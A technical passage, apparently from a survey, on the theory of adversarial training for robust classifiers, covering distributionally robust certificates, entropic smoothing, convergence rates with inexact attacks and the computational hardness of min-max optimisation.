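A bound that holds everywhere can be built up layer by layer, but it is usually far too large to use. Suppose each layer stretches distances by at most a factor a > 1, and its derivative changes by at most b per unit of distance. By the chain rule, the curvature constant cₖ of the first k layers satisfies

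cₖ₊₁ ≤ a·cₖ + b·a²ᵏ.

With a = 2 and b = 1, the bound on curvature is 120 for four layers and about 524,000 for ten. The bound on the gradient for ten layers is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For ten layers, a penalty large enough to guarantee strong concavity under these bounds would therefore limit the perturbation to about 0.002, on images whose average length is 9.21. Actual networks may curve much less, but justifying a smaller penalty would then require measuring the curvature, and a measurement covers only the points where it was made.

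### The certificate and the radius it covers

Sinha and colleagues compute their certificate, the duality bound γρ + Fᵧ(θ), for the trained network. The bound is exact at the achieved budget ρ̂, which is the average transport cost of the worst-case perturbations under penalty γ, and is usually somewhat loose at any other budget.

For the logistic example with γ = 2.5 and cost ½‖z − x‖², the surrogate is log 2 − 0.25 ≈ 0.443 and the achieved radius is 0.447.

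| Euclidean radius | True worst loss | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.443 |
| 0.2 | 0.454 | 0.493 |
| 0.447 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.894 | 1.313 | 1.443 |

With the full squared distance as the cost, the certificate covers every attack that moves each example by at most √ρ̂. It bounds the average loss, which in turn bounds the error rate, because a misclassified example has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. A certified loss of 0.07 therefore allows an error rate of at most about 10%.

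The certificate needs an upper bound on each surrogate φᵧ, but gradient ascent alone gives a lower bound. Strong concavity makes an upper bound possible by limiting how far the maximum can lie above the value at which the ascent stopped. For the 2% of images where the condition failed, the true value could be higher than the one computed. Sinha and colleagues left the statistical error for new data out of their plots and acknowledge that it may be too large for security-critical use. A certificate computed directly on a test set does not need this error term, but it applies only to perturbations of that set.

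### Why ReLUs and the maximum norm break the argument

A ReLU network can have an upward kink, and no finite penalty makes the penalised loss concave there. For example, the loss |z| is the sum of two ReLUs. If the original input is x = 0, the penalised loss |z| − γz²/2 has two maximisers, 1/γ and −1/γ, for every penalty weight γ > 0. Raising γ only brings them closer together.

Replacing the kink with a smooth curve makes the theorem apply again, though perhaps only over a tiny distance. The smooth function √(z² + s²) has slope at most 1 and curvature at most 1/s, so G/C = s. If s = 0.001, strong concavity limits the adversary to moves shorter than 0.001. A smooth activation therefore helps in practice only if its slope changes gradually over distances as large as the attacks.

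The maximum norm fails for a different reason. Sinha and colleagues point out that subtracting a multiple of its square does not add downward curvature in every direction. The cost depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so the adversary can change the other pixels by up to that amount without raising the cost. For instance, if the loss is δ₁ + δ₂² and the cost is ½max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|)², then for any γ > 2 there are two worst perturbations, (t, t) and (t, −t), with t = 1/(γ − 2). Under the Euclidean cost, there is only one for any γ > 2, at (1/γ, 0).

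One could instead choose a Euclidean radius large enough to contain the maximum-norm attacks, but on MNIST that radius would be nearly the length of an average image. Mądry and colleagues allowed each of the 784 pixels to change by up to 0.3, and an attack that changes every pixel by 0.3 has Euclidean length 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. Sinha and colleagues proposed a heuristic algorithm for the maximum-norm cost, but their convergence theorem does not cover that algorithm.

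### Fixing the radius instead of the price

A user usually knows which radius ρ matters, but not which penalty γ corresponds to it. Given the duality formula R(ρ) = min over γ of {γρ + Fᵧ(θ)}, a natural approach is to fix ρ and train θ and γ together. The derivative of γρ + Fᵧ(θ) in γ is ρ minus the average transport cost of the worst perturbations. Gradient descent therefore raises γ when this average exceeds ρ and lowers γ when it falls below ρ.

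*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) lists the settings in which earlier methods could solve the problem with a fixed budget, or radius. For smooth losses, efficient first-order methods required a budget small enough for the inner problem to be strongly concave at the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

A bound on the optimal price shows how restrictive this is. Le (2025), in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization*, derives one from the fact that the adversary may leave every example unchanged. The surrogate loss is then never below the clean loss, so at fixed θ

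optimal γ ≤ (R(ρ) − clean loss)/ρ.

If the adversary can raise the average loss by at most M, the optimal multiplier γ exceeds C only when the budget ρ is less than M/C. At larger budgets, the optimal γ is too small to guarantee that the inner problem is concave, whichever algorithm is used. Later work therefore changed the maximization problem itself.

### A log-average in place of the maximum

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, keep a fixed radius in any norm and let the adversary choose a probability distribution over perturbations instead of a single one. The adversary pays τ times the relative entropy between its distribution and the uniform distribution on the allowed ball. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution departs from another. The worst-case loss on an example then becomes

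ψ(θ; x) = τ·log( average over δ of exp(ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)/τ) ),

where δ is uniformly distributed over the ball. As the smoothing level τ goes to zero, ψ approaches the true maximum. As τ grows, it approaches the average loss under random noise.

The adversary's problem is now strongly concave for every loss, because the expected loss is linear in the distribution and the entropy term is strongly concave. Its only solution gives δ a probability proportional to exp(ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)/τ). By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of ψ is the average of ∇ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) under that distribution. When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, this averages their gradients instead of picking one arbitrarily.

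In the toy case θδ, smoothing rounds off the kink of |θ|, and the slope becomes coth(θ/τ) − τ/θ, where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. At θ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1 this slope is about 0.03, which has the correct sign, whereas an attack that returned δ = −1 there gave a slope of −1. Smoothing also introduces an error in the loss. At θ = 1 the smoothed loss is too low by τ·log(2/τ), which is 0.30 for τ = 0.1 and 0.05 for τ = 0.01. Le proves a bound of the same form, a constant times τ|log τ|, for the version with a transport cost.

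On images the error can be much larger, because nearly all perturbations in a high-dimensional ball do little to raise the loss. For example, if the loss is linear in 784 pixels that contribute equally, and the worst maximum-norm perturbation raises it by 1, the smoothed loss with τ = 0.1 rises by only 0.002. Bringing the smoothed loss within 0.1 of the true worst loss requires a τ of about 0.00003.

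### Estimating the smoothed gradient

The average over the ball has no closed form for a neural network, so the algorithm draws m random perturbations and weights their gradients by exp(loss/τ), with the weights scaled to add up to 1. This estimate is biased because the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average. For fixed τ, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m. With m = 1, the only weight is always 1, so the method simply trains on randomly perturbed inputs.

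Wang, Gao and Xie analyse two estimators. The simpler one draws 2ᴸ perturbations for each example. The other is a multilevel Monte Carlo estimator, as in the penalty problem, but its levels are sample sizes instead of blocks of ascent steps. It picks a random level k between 0 and L, draws 2ᵏ perturbations, computes the gradient from all of them and subtracts the average of the two gradients computed from each half separately. After reweighting, this estimator has the same bias as the simpler one, but the expected number of perturbations grows like L instead of 2ᴸ.

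With these estimators, they prove that stochastic gradient descent comes within ε of the minimum after order ε⁻² samples, up to logarithmic factors, if the loss is convex in θ. If the loss is nonconvex in θ, it reaches an ε-stationary point after order ε⁻⁴ samples, again up to logarithmic factors. This is the same dependence on ε as in the penalty method, but the loss does not have to be concave in the input.

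But the counts are for the smoothed loss at a fixed τ, and a small τ makes sampling much harder. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) bounds the variance of a similar estimator by an expression that grows exponentially as the smoothing level falls. In the linear example with 784 pixels, even the best of a million uniformly random perturbations achieves only about a tenth of the possible increase in loss. When τ is tiny, the estimator puts almost all its weight on that one sample, and a single gradient step (FGSM) would easily beat it. Wang, Gao and Xie report state-of-the-art results against several attacks, so the smoothed objective can be useful for training even when it approximates the maximum poorly.

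Their earlier Sinkhorn method smooths the fixed-budget problem. With the cost ½‖z − x‖², it draws z from a normal distribution centred on x with variance s in each coordinate, and minimises

γρ̄ + γs · average over examples of log( average over z of exp(ℓ(θ, z, y)/(γs)) )

over θ and γ, where ρ̄ is an adjusted budget. For a linear loss, Wang, Gao and Xie show that the smoothed problem has the same form as the original one, with ρ̄ in place of ρ. For losses convex in θ, their algorithm comes within ε of the minimum after order ε⁻² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

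Here too, sampling limits how far the method can move an input. For an adversary to move the input of a linear loss by a distance D, the sample weights vary so much that a usable estimate takes about exp(D²/s) samples, where s is the variance of the noise. With D = 1.5 and a thousand samples, s must be at least 0.33. On MNIST, noise of that variance has a typical length of 16, well above the average image's length of 9.21.

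### Work from 2025 and 2026 without strong concavity

Le asks whether training on the smoothed loss also solves the original problem as τ goes to zero. The smoothed gradients cannot converge uniformly to the true ones near a kink. For |θ|, the smoothed slope takes every value between −1 and 1, while the true slope is −1 or 1 everywhere except at zero. Le instead proves that each smoothed gradient is close to a Clarke subgradient at some nearby point. For a small enough τ, the stationary points of the smoothed problem are therefore close to those of the original.

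Le also gives a rate for an algorithm that reduces τ in proportion to 1/k and the step size in proportion to 1/√k, where k counts the steps. If the loss is weakly convex in θ and further conditions hold, the expected squared gradient norm of the Moreau envelope after N steps is of order

log N/√N + sampling error.

This again corresponds to about ε⁻⁴ steps, now for the unsmoothed objective. The sampling error sets an error floor, as the attack's error does in the penalty method. Le gives no practical rule for how many perturbations are needed to keep the sampling error small, so the result gives the number of training steps but not the computation each step needs. The result also requires the penalty weight to stay above a positive lower limit, so that the penalty outweighs the growth of the loss at distant inputs.

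Villuendas and colleagues show how much computation that work can require. They combine entropic smoothing with a method for constrained problems and test it on traffic routing and on choosing network connections with uncertain costs. Their losses are convex in the decision variables but need not be concave in the data. For a network with 50 nodes and 350 possible connections, each random scenario is a 350 × 350 table of numbers. Even with only ten samples for each of 100 training examples, a full gradient requires about 122 million random numbers, so they use small batches.

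A certificate can also be obtained without assuming concavity. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, measures how much the loss can rise when an input moves by at most t. For a squared-distance budget, Chu plots the largest such rise over the examples against t² and takes the lowest concave curve that lies above the plot. The height of that curve at the budget is an upper bound on the increase in average loss. The theorem does not require the loss to be Lipschitz or even differentiable.

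In the logistic example at radius 0.447, this bound gives the exact worst loss, 0.693. A bound based only on the steepest possible slope gives 1.313, while extrapolating from the gradient at the clean input gives 0.582, which is too low to be a certificate. But for a deep network, finding the largest rise within t is the original inner problem. Chu therefore replaces it with a looser quantity, the adversarial score, computed layer by layer, including for attention layers. In a regression experiment, the score gave tighter bounds than the slope-based certificate. The score certifies a network after training, but it does not give a gradient of the robust loss or a convergence rate for training on that loss.

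## 2018 to 2020: guarantees when the inner problem is not concave

A small inner gap guarantees a small gradient bias when the inner problem is strongly concave, but not in general. In the toy case θδ, an attack that returns δ = −1 at θ = 0.001 has an inner gap of only 0.002 but gives a gradient of −1 instead of +1, a bias of 2. At θ = 0.000001 the gap is a thousand times smaller and the bias is still 2, so no positive bound on the gap, however small, guarantees a bias below 2.

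The proofs from this period therefore rely on a weaker fact instead of bounding the bias. The loss at the perturbation found is at most the worst-case loss at every θ, not just at the current parameters. How much follows from this depends on the shape of the loss in θ but not in δ, so these results allow any norm and any radius.

### Losses convex in θ

As before, g(θ, δ) is the loss on one example and φ(θ) is its largest value over the allowed perturbations. Suppose that g is convex in θ for each fixed δ. This holds for logistic regression, and also for a network with the logistic loss when training adjusts only the last layer's weights. The network's loss can still have many peaks as a function of the pixels.

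Let the attack return δ̂ with an inner gap of at most η, and let v = ∇g(θ, δ̂). For every u,

φ(u) ≥ g(u, δ̂) ≥ g(θ, δ̂) + v·(u − θ) ≥ φ(θ) − η + v·(u − θ).

The first inequality holds because φ is a maximum, the second because g is convex in θ, and the third because the gap is at most η. A vector v with φ(u) ≥ φ(θ) − η + v·(u − θ) for all u is an η-subgradient of φ at θ. In the toy case, the wrong-signed gradient −1 at θ = 0.001 gives the line 0.001 − 0.002 − (u − 0.001) = −u, which is never above |u|. This is the correct gradient on the other side of the kink, 0.001 away.

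Averaging these inequalities over the training set gives the same statement for the robust loss F, with the average gap in place of η. Now let θ⋆ minimise F, let D be the distance from the starting parameters to θ⋆, and let M² bound the mean squared length of the sampled gradients. After one step of size α, the expected squared distance to θ⋆ is at most

‖θ − θ⋆‖² − 2α(F(θ) − min F − η) + α²M².

So a step brings the parameters closer to θ⋆ on average whenever the robust loss is more than η + αM²/2 above its minimum. Summing over T steps and dividing by 2αT gives

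average of E[F(θ)] − min F ≤ D²/(2αT) + αM²/2 + η.

The step size α = D/(M√T) minimizes the right-hand side, making it DM/√T + η. Because F is convex, its value at the average of the parameters visited is at most the average of its values at those parameters. In expectation, averaged stochastic gradient descent therefore ends within DM/√T + η of the smallest robust loss, however large the bias was.

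An example from Liang and colleagues shows that no analysis can improve the η in this bound. They take a one-layer ReLU network with squared loss, for which g(θ, δ) = max(θδ, 0)² with δ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss is θ². At θ = 1, the point δ = 0 is stationary for the attack, and the gradient there with respect to θ is zero, so training never changes θ. The inner gap is 1, and the robust loss is exactly 1 above its minimum.

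The bound also explains why θ hovered around 1 in the earlier example, θδ + δ². The gap was about 2 just below θ = 1 and 0 just above, so it averaged about 1, and the robust loss stayed 1 above its minimum.

### Linear classifiers on separable data

For a linear classifier the attack has a closed form, so η = 0, and the general rate of 1/√T turns out to be pessimistic. Charles and colleagues assume that inputs have length at most 1, and that some linear classifier puts every example on the correct side of its boundary at a distance of at least m, where m exceeds the Euclidean radius r. With exact attacks on the whole training set, suitable step sizes and weights that start at zero, the robust logistic loss after t steps is at most

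1/t + (¼ + (ln t)²/(m − r)²)/S,

where S is the sum of the step sizes after the first step. For m = 1 and r = 0.5, their theorem allows a constant step of about 0.235. The bound is then 0.144 after 10,000 steps and 0.023 after 100,000, a reduction by a factor of 6.4. A rate of 1/√T would give a factor of 3.2. The faster rate is possible because this loss has a kink only at zero weights. The weights soon grow past a fixed length, and from then on training runs where the loss is smooth.

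Charles and colleagues prove a similar rate, with high probability, for the average of the weights when each step uses one random example. They also show that if the robust loss is at most (ln 2)/n, every example lies at least r from the boundary. This is because no single example can then have a worst-case loss above ln 2, so the classifier gets every example right under every permitted perturbation.

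They introduce the argument with the Perceptron, a classical rule that changes the weights only after a mistake. The adversarial version counts an example as a mistake if some permitted perturbation makes the answer wrong, and then adds yx − r·w/‖w‖ to the weights w. Let w⋆ be the unit vector that separates the data at distance m. Each update raises w·w⋆ by at least m − r and raises ‖w‖² by at most (1 + r)². After k updates from zero weights,

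k(m − r) ≤ w·w⋆ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √k·(1 + r),

so the number of updates is at most ((1 + r)/(m − r))². With m = 1 this is 9 for r = 0.5 and 361 for r = 0.9.

Ordinary gradient descent can be far slower. With a single example x = (1, 0), label +1 and starting weights (0, c), the gradient never changes the second weight, and the first grows only like ln t. To put the example at distance r from the boundary, the first weight must reach rc/√(1 − r²), which takes about exp(rc/√(1 − r²)) steps. With c = 3, that is six steps for r = 0.5, nearly 500 for r = 0.9 and more than a billion for r = 0.99. Charles and colleagues state a longer time, exp(c/(1 − r)), which is also exponential but too pessimistic. It gives about 400 steps instead of six for c = 3 and r = 0.5. Adversarial training avoids this slowdown because its gradient contains the term r·w/‖w‖, which also shrinks the second weight.

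Training on adversarial examples without gradient steps is not enough to guarantee robustness either. Charles and colleagues keep every adversarial example found so far and refit the classifier to all of them, accepting any linear separator. In the worst case, the classifiers still pass close to the data after exponentially many rounds in the input dimension. This happens because a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are far apart, and the successive classifiers can go through them one by one.

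The experiments used 102 points in the plane, drawn mostly from two circles, and two species from the Iris dataset of flower measurements. With radii r of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, adversarial training quickly reached a distance of r and then slowed down, while ordinary training took much longer to reach the same distance. Adversarial training also reduced the loss on the clean data faster than ordinary training, although it does not minimise that loss directly.

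### Losses smooth but not convex in θ

For most neural networks the loss is not convex in θ. Suppose instead that ∇g(θ, δ) changes with θ at a rate of at most A, the constant from the penalty method. The graph of g can then dip below its tangent plane, but by no more than (A/2)‖u − θ‖². The chain of inequalities becomes

φ(u) ≥ φ(θ) − η + v·(u − θ) − (A/2)‖u − θ‖².

With η = 0, this inequality is the weak convexity of φ shown earlier, and the average F is also weakly convex. The smoothness assumption excludes some ReLU networks, because their loss can have a downward kink in θ. For example, adding a multiple of θ² to −|θ| never makes it convex.

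Because F can have kinks at its minima, the convergence proofs track the gradient of its Moreau envelope. With λ = 1/(2A), the envelope is

E(θ) = min over w of { F(w) + A‖w − θ‖² }.

If ŵ is the minimising w, which is unique, the gradient of the envelope is 2A(θ − ŵ).

The function |θ² − 1|, which Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions*, use as an illustration, shows how this works. It is the robust loss for g(θ, δ) = δ(θ² − 1) with δ between −1 and 1, so A = 2, and adding θ² gives the convex function max(2θ² − 1, 1). It has minima with kinks at θ = 1 and θ = −1 and a smooth local maximum at θ = 0. The envelope is the minimum over w of |w² − 1| + 2(w − θ)², and it behaves as follows:

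- For θ between 0.5 and 1.5, the minimising ŵ is 1, so the envelope is 2(θ − 1)² and its gradient is 4(θ − 1). At θ = 1.01 the robust loss has slope 2.02, but the envelope has slope 0.04.
- For θ between −0.5 and 0.5, ŵ = 2θ and the gradient is −4θ. At θ = 0.01 the envelope has slope −0.04, although the robust loss is 0.9999, almost at its local maximum.

If the envelope gradient at θ has length at most ε, then some point ŵ within ε/(2A) of θ has a robust loss no higher than θ has, and F has a subgradient of length at most ε at ŵ. The gradient at θ may still be large, and the robust loss may still be high. Training does not compute ŵ, and measuring the envelope gradient would require minimising the exact robust loss plus a quadratic term.

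Nurminskii had proved that the stochastic subgradient method approaches stationary points of weakly convex functions, but its rate remained unknown. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate O(k^(−1/4)) on weakly convex functions*, supplied one. Let Δ be the difference between the envelope at the starting point and min F. With a suitable constant step size, the expected squared envelope gradient at a randomly chosen step is at most

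4M√(AΔ/T).

It therefore takes about 16AM²Δ/ε⁴ steps to reduce the norm of the envelope's gradient to ε. The number of steps grows as 1/ε⁴, as it does for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth function. The envelope is used only in the proof, not in the method itself.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, extended the result to inexact attacks. If every attack has a gap of at most η, the bound becomes

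4M√(AΔ/T) + 4Aη.

They prove it for gradients of the full objective, but the argument also works for sampled gradients. By the definition of the envelope, its value after a step is at most F(ŵ) + A‖θ − αv − ŵ‖². Expanding the square gives

E(θ − αv) ≤ E(θ) + 2Aα·v·(ŵ − θ) + Aα²‖v‖².

Taking the average over the random draw and applying the inequality for an inexact attack at u = ŵ gives

v·(ŵ − θ) ≤ F(ŵ) − F(θ) + η + (A/2)‖ŵ − θ‖².

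The function that ŵ minimises, F(w) + A‖w − θ‖², is convex with curvature at least A. Its value at θ, which is F(θ), therefore exceeds its minimum by at least (A/2)‖ŵ − θ‖². It follows that

F(ŵ) − F(θ) + (A/2)‖ŵ − θ‖² ≤ −A‖ŵ − θ‖² = −‖∇E(θ)‖²/(4A).

Together these lines show that one step changes the envelope by at most

−(α/2)‖∇E(θ)‖² + 2Aαη + Aα²M²

on average. Summing over T steps and choosing α = √(Δ/(AM²T)) yields the theorem.

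The last term contains M², a bound on the whole squared gradient, whereas the penalty method's proof has only the variance σ² of the sampled gradients. Computing gradients on the full training set removes the variance, but the gradient still jumps at kinks, so this proof still gives a rate of ε⁻⁴. For functions that are also convex, Davis and Drusvyatskiy outline faster ways to reach a small envelope gradient. Running the method in two stages takes on the order of ε^(−8/3) steps, and running it in many rounds takes on the order of ε⁻², up to logarithmic factors.

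### How much the floor can hide

The floor 4Aη cannot be lowered by more than a factor of two. Let

g(θ, δ) = 0.2δ − ½(θ − δ)²,

with θ between 0 and 9 and δ between 0 and 10. The worst perturbation is δ = θ + 0.2, and the robust loss is 0.2θ + 0.02. If the attack always stops at δ = θ, its gap is 0.02 and the gradient with respect to θ is zero. Training stays wherever it starts, although the robust loss has slope 0.2 everywhere. The squared slope is 0.04, and with A = 1 the floor is 0.08.

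When θ starts at 9, the robust loss remains 1.8 above its minimum, which is 90 times the gap. The bound for convex losses requires the loss to be convex in θ at each fixed perturbation, not only after taking the maximum. In this example the robust loss is a straight line and therefore convex, but g curves downwards in θ at every fixed δ, so the gradient found is not an η-subgradient and the bound does not apply.

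### Why a nearly global maximiser is hard to find

In all these bounds, η is the gap from the global maximum. A local maximum found by PGD can fall short of the global maximum by any amount, and PGD gives no upper bound on the global maximum that could be used to compute the gap. When the inner problem is strongly concave, the norm of the gradient that the attack computes bounds the gap.

The NP-hardness result for ReLU networks is based on *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which reduced 3-SAT to a question about a network's output. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a set of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Sinha and colleagues applied this reduction to attacks. They showed that a method that could always find the largest loss over a box of perturbations could also determine whether the loss reaches a given level,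 and so could solve 3-SAT.

One hidden layer of ReLUs is enough to show the idea. Let each input lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes

1 − ReLU(c − a − b),

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. An adversary could cheat by setting every input to ½, which makes every clause equal to 1. To prevent this, let k be the number of clauses and add k·|2a − 1| for each variable a, using two ReLUs. Rounding an input by a distance t to the nearer end of its range now gains 2kt from this term and loses at most kt from the clauses, so some maximum has only zeros and ones.

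With d variables, the largest output is k + kd if the clauses can all be true together, and at most k − 1 + kd if they cannot. An attack that always came within less than 1 of the maximum would therefore solve 3-SAT, so approximating the maximum this closely is NP-hard. The construction does not rule out coarser approximations, because 1 is a small fraction of an output near k(d + 1). It also does not show that maximisation is this hard for the networks people train. Katz and colleagues built an exact solver and applied it to networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. It handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, but any exact solver may need exponential time.

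Smooth units do not remove the obstacle, because even maximising a quadratic function over a box is NP-hard, although it is tractable over a Euclidean ball. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) therefore replaces the loss on a ball with a linear or quadratic approximation in δ, which an algorithm can maximise globally. If the input gradient changes at a rate of at most C, the linear approximation is off by at most Cr²/2 anywhere in a ball of radius r, so its maximiser has a gap of at most Cr². With C = 1 and r = 0.1, a single gradient step gives η ≤ 0.01. For the maximum-norm attacks on MNIST, whose Euclidean length can reach 8.4, the same bound is about 70C, which guarantees almost nothing.

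### Settling for a local solution

A weaker goal is to find a local equilibrium, which is a pair (θ, δ) where, within a set distance, the minimising side cannot lower the objective by a set amount and the maximising side cannot raise it by that amount. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) shows that when the distance is small enough, an equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the hardest of them, which include finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. For larger distances an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

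That proof used joint constraints, in which the moves open to one side depend on the other's choice. In adversarial training the allowed perturbations do not depend on θ, so the result left that case open. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that joint constraints can make even a problem with a bilinear objective PPAD-hard when the two sides face different constraints.

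*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) closed the gap by proving PPAD-hardness when each side has its own fixed set, including when every variable ranges over an interval. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) then showed the same hardness for quadratic objectives in which no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. This holds even when the permitted error shrinks only polynomially with the size of the problem. Such an objective can contain a product like δ₁δ₂, which is linear in each pixel alone but curves upwards when both move together, so the inner problem is not concave.

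*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) extends hardness to two dimensions, but for the smaller class CLS. This class also contains the problem of finding a point where gradient descent stops. Grid search can find moderately accurate solutions in two dimensions, so the result matters only when the solution must be correct to many digits.

These theorems concern equilibria, which may be poor substitutes for a minimum of the robust loss. Jin and colleagues give the example 0.2θδ − cos δ. The robust loss is smallest at θ = 0, where δ = π and δ = −π are equally harmful and worse than any other perturbation. The slope in θ has magnitude of about 0.63 at both, so neither forms a stationary pair with θ = 0. The only stationary pair in the interior is θ = 0 with δ = 0, the least harmful perturbation nearby. A local search that converged to this pair would therefore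 find a loss of −1, although the worst-case loss at θ = 0 is 1.

### What η-accuracy buys

The table compares the three kinds of guarantee. The numbers in the third column are for η = 0.01, A = B = 1, μ = 0.1 and enough training steps that the first term of each bound is negligible. In the last row, L = A + B²/μ and Δ refers to the penalised objective.

| Assumption on the loss | Bound after T steps | What η = 0.01 guarantees | Reaching a gap of η |
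|---|---|---|---|
| Convex in θ for each δ | excess robust loss ≤ DM/√T + η | a loss within 0.01 of the minimum | closed form for linear classifiers, NP-hard for some fixed ReLU features |
| Smooth in θ for each δ | squared envelope gradient ≤ 4M√(AΔ/T) + 4Aη | a point within 0.1 that has a subgradient of length at most 0.2 | NP-hard in general |
| Smooth, and strongly concave in the input after the penalty | squared gradient ≤ σ√(8LΔ/T) + 2B²η/μ | a gradient of length at most 0.45 | about κ·ln(1/η) ascent steps, up to a constant |

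Making the attack four times as accurate divides the floor on the loss by four in the convex case, but only halves the floor on the gradient's length in the other two cases. The floor for smooth losses does not depend on μ, so it stays finite as the inner problem flattens, unlike the floor in the strongly concave case. But it bounds a weaker quantity, and it assumes an accuracy that an attack is guaranteed to reach only in special cases.

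The inner problem can be tractable without being strongly concave. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) cites the hardness results as a reason to study inner problems with more structure, including those that satisfy the PŁ condition. Under that condition, gradient ascent can stop only at a global maximum, even when the inner problem is not concave and has several maximisers.

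## 2019 to 2026: updating model and perturbation together, and what it costs

In a nested loop, every attack starts afresh from the clean input or a random point. Stochastic gradient descent ascent (SGDA) keeps the perturbation from one iteration to the next and takes one step on it for each step on the model:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇f(θₜ, δₜ)

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + β∇ₓf(θₜ, δₜ))

Here f is the loss minus any penalty on the perturbation, F(θ) is the maximum of f over δ, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. An alternating version uses the new θₜ₊₁ in the second line. Most of the theory treats δ as one variable shared by all the data.

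The descent step uses the gradient at δₜ, which is usually not the worst perturbation for θₜ. SGDA is therefore inexact gradient descent on F, and its error depends on how closely δₜ follows a maximiser that moves as the model changes. The timescale ratio β/α sets how fast the perturbation can move relative to the model.

A small example shows that the ratio β/α matters even with exact gradients. Let f(θ, δ) = −θ²/2 + θδ − μδ²/2 with 0 < μ < 1, and let κ = 1/μ. The maximiser is δ = κθ, so F(θ) = (κ − 1)θ²/2, which has its minimum at θ = 0. One simultaneous update multiplies the pair (θ, δ) by a matrix with determinant 1 + α − βμ + αβ(1 − μ). If β/α is κ or less, the determinant exceeds 1, and training moves away from the minimum from almost every starting point. For the general case, Ha cites a 2022 theorem by Haochuan Li and colleagues that, under strong concavity, a ratio of order κ is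 enough for convergence from nearby starting points and ratios of lower order can fail.

### The tracking error

Lin and colleagues proved convergence from any starting point by following the distance eₜ between δₜ and the current maximiser δ⋆(θₜ). Suppose that f is strongly concave in δ, that K bounds all the smoothness constants of f, and that the gradients are exact. Three facts are enough:

- The gradient bias is at most Keₜ, so for α ≤ 1/((1 + κ)K) the earlier descent inequality becomes F(θₜ₊₁) ≤ F(θₜ) − (α/2)‖∇F(θₜ)‖² + (α/2)K²eₜ².
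- An ascent step of size β = 1/K shortens the distance to the current maximiser by at least a fraction 1/(2κ).
- The maximiser moves at most κ times as far as θ, and θ moves by at most α(‖∇F(θₜ)‖ + Keₜ).

The last two give

eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ) + καK)·eₜ + κα‖∇F(θₜ)‖.

With α = 1/(8κ²K), the factor in front of eₜ is at most 1 − 1/(4κ). Each movement of the maximiser then adds an error that fades over about 4κ steps. If the gradient changes slowly, the accumulated error is at most about 4κ · κα‖∇F‖ = ‖∇F‖/(2K), which makes the bias at most half the true gradient. Summing the squares without assuming slow change gives

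K²·Σeₜ² ≤ ½Σ‖∇F(θₜ)‖² + 8κK²e₀².

Inserted into the summed descent inequality, this yields

average of ‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ (32κ²KΔ + 16κK²e₀²)/T,

where Δ is again F at the start minus its infimum. The number of steps is of order κ²/ε², as in the theorem of Lin and colleagues. The timescale ratio here is 8κ². One factor of κ comes from the number of ascent steps that correct an error, the other from the speed of the maximiser.

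With exact gradients, the nested loop needs almost the same number of gradient evaluations as SGDA. Its model steps are about κ times larger, and it runs κ ascent steps, times a logarithmic factor, between them. SGDA splits each large model step into about κ small ones and takes an ascent step after each, which removes the logarithmic factor.

Sampling noise keeps δ from converging exactly to the inner maximizer. With a batch of m samples, the noise in each ascent step adds at most σ²/(mK²) to the squared distance between them, while the ascent removes a fraction 1/κ of that distance. The squared distance therefore levels off near κσ²/(mK²), and the squared gradient bias near κσ²/m. Reducing the squared bias to ε² requires a batch of order κσ²/ε² samples. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 samples at κ = 10 and 10,000 at κ = 100, up to constants. Over κ²/ε² steps, the total is of order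 κ³σ²/ε⁴ sampled gradients. With one sample per step, Lin and colleagues could prove only a bound of order κ³/ε⁵, and they left open whether the extra factor of 1/ε was necessary.

### When the inner problem is only concave

If f is concave but not strongly concave in δ, the maximiser can jump, as in the toy case θδ, so the distance to it is no longer useful. Lin and colleagues instead track the inner gap, because F changes by at most M times the distance θ moves, where M bounds the length of the parameter gradients.

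They divide the run into blocks of N steps and compare δₜ throughout a block with the maximiser δ° from its first step. For an ascent step of size 1/K, concavity gives

f(θₜ, δ°) − f(θₜ, δₜ₊₁) ≤ (K/2)(‖δₜ − δ°‖² − ‖δₜ₊₁ − δ°‖²).

Over a block the right-hand sides add up to at most KD²/2, where D is the diameter of the set of allowed perturbations. Using an outdated maximiser costs about αM²N more on average, because θ has moved since the block began. The average inner gap is therefore roughly

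KD²/(2N) + αM²N,

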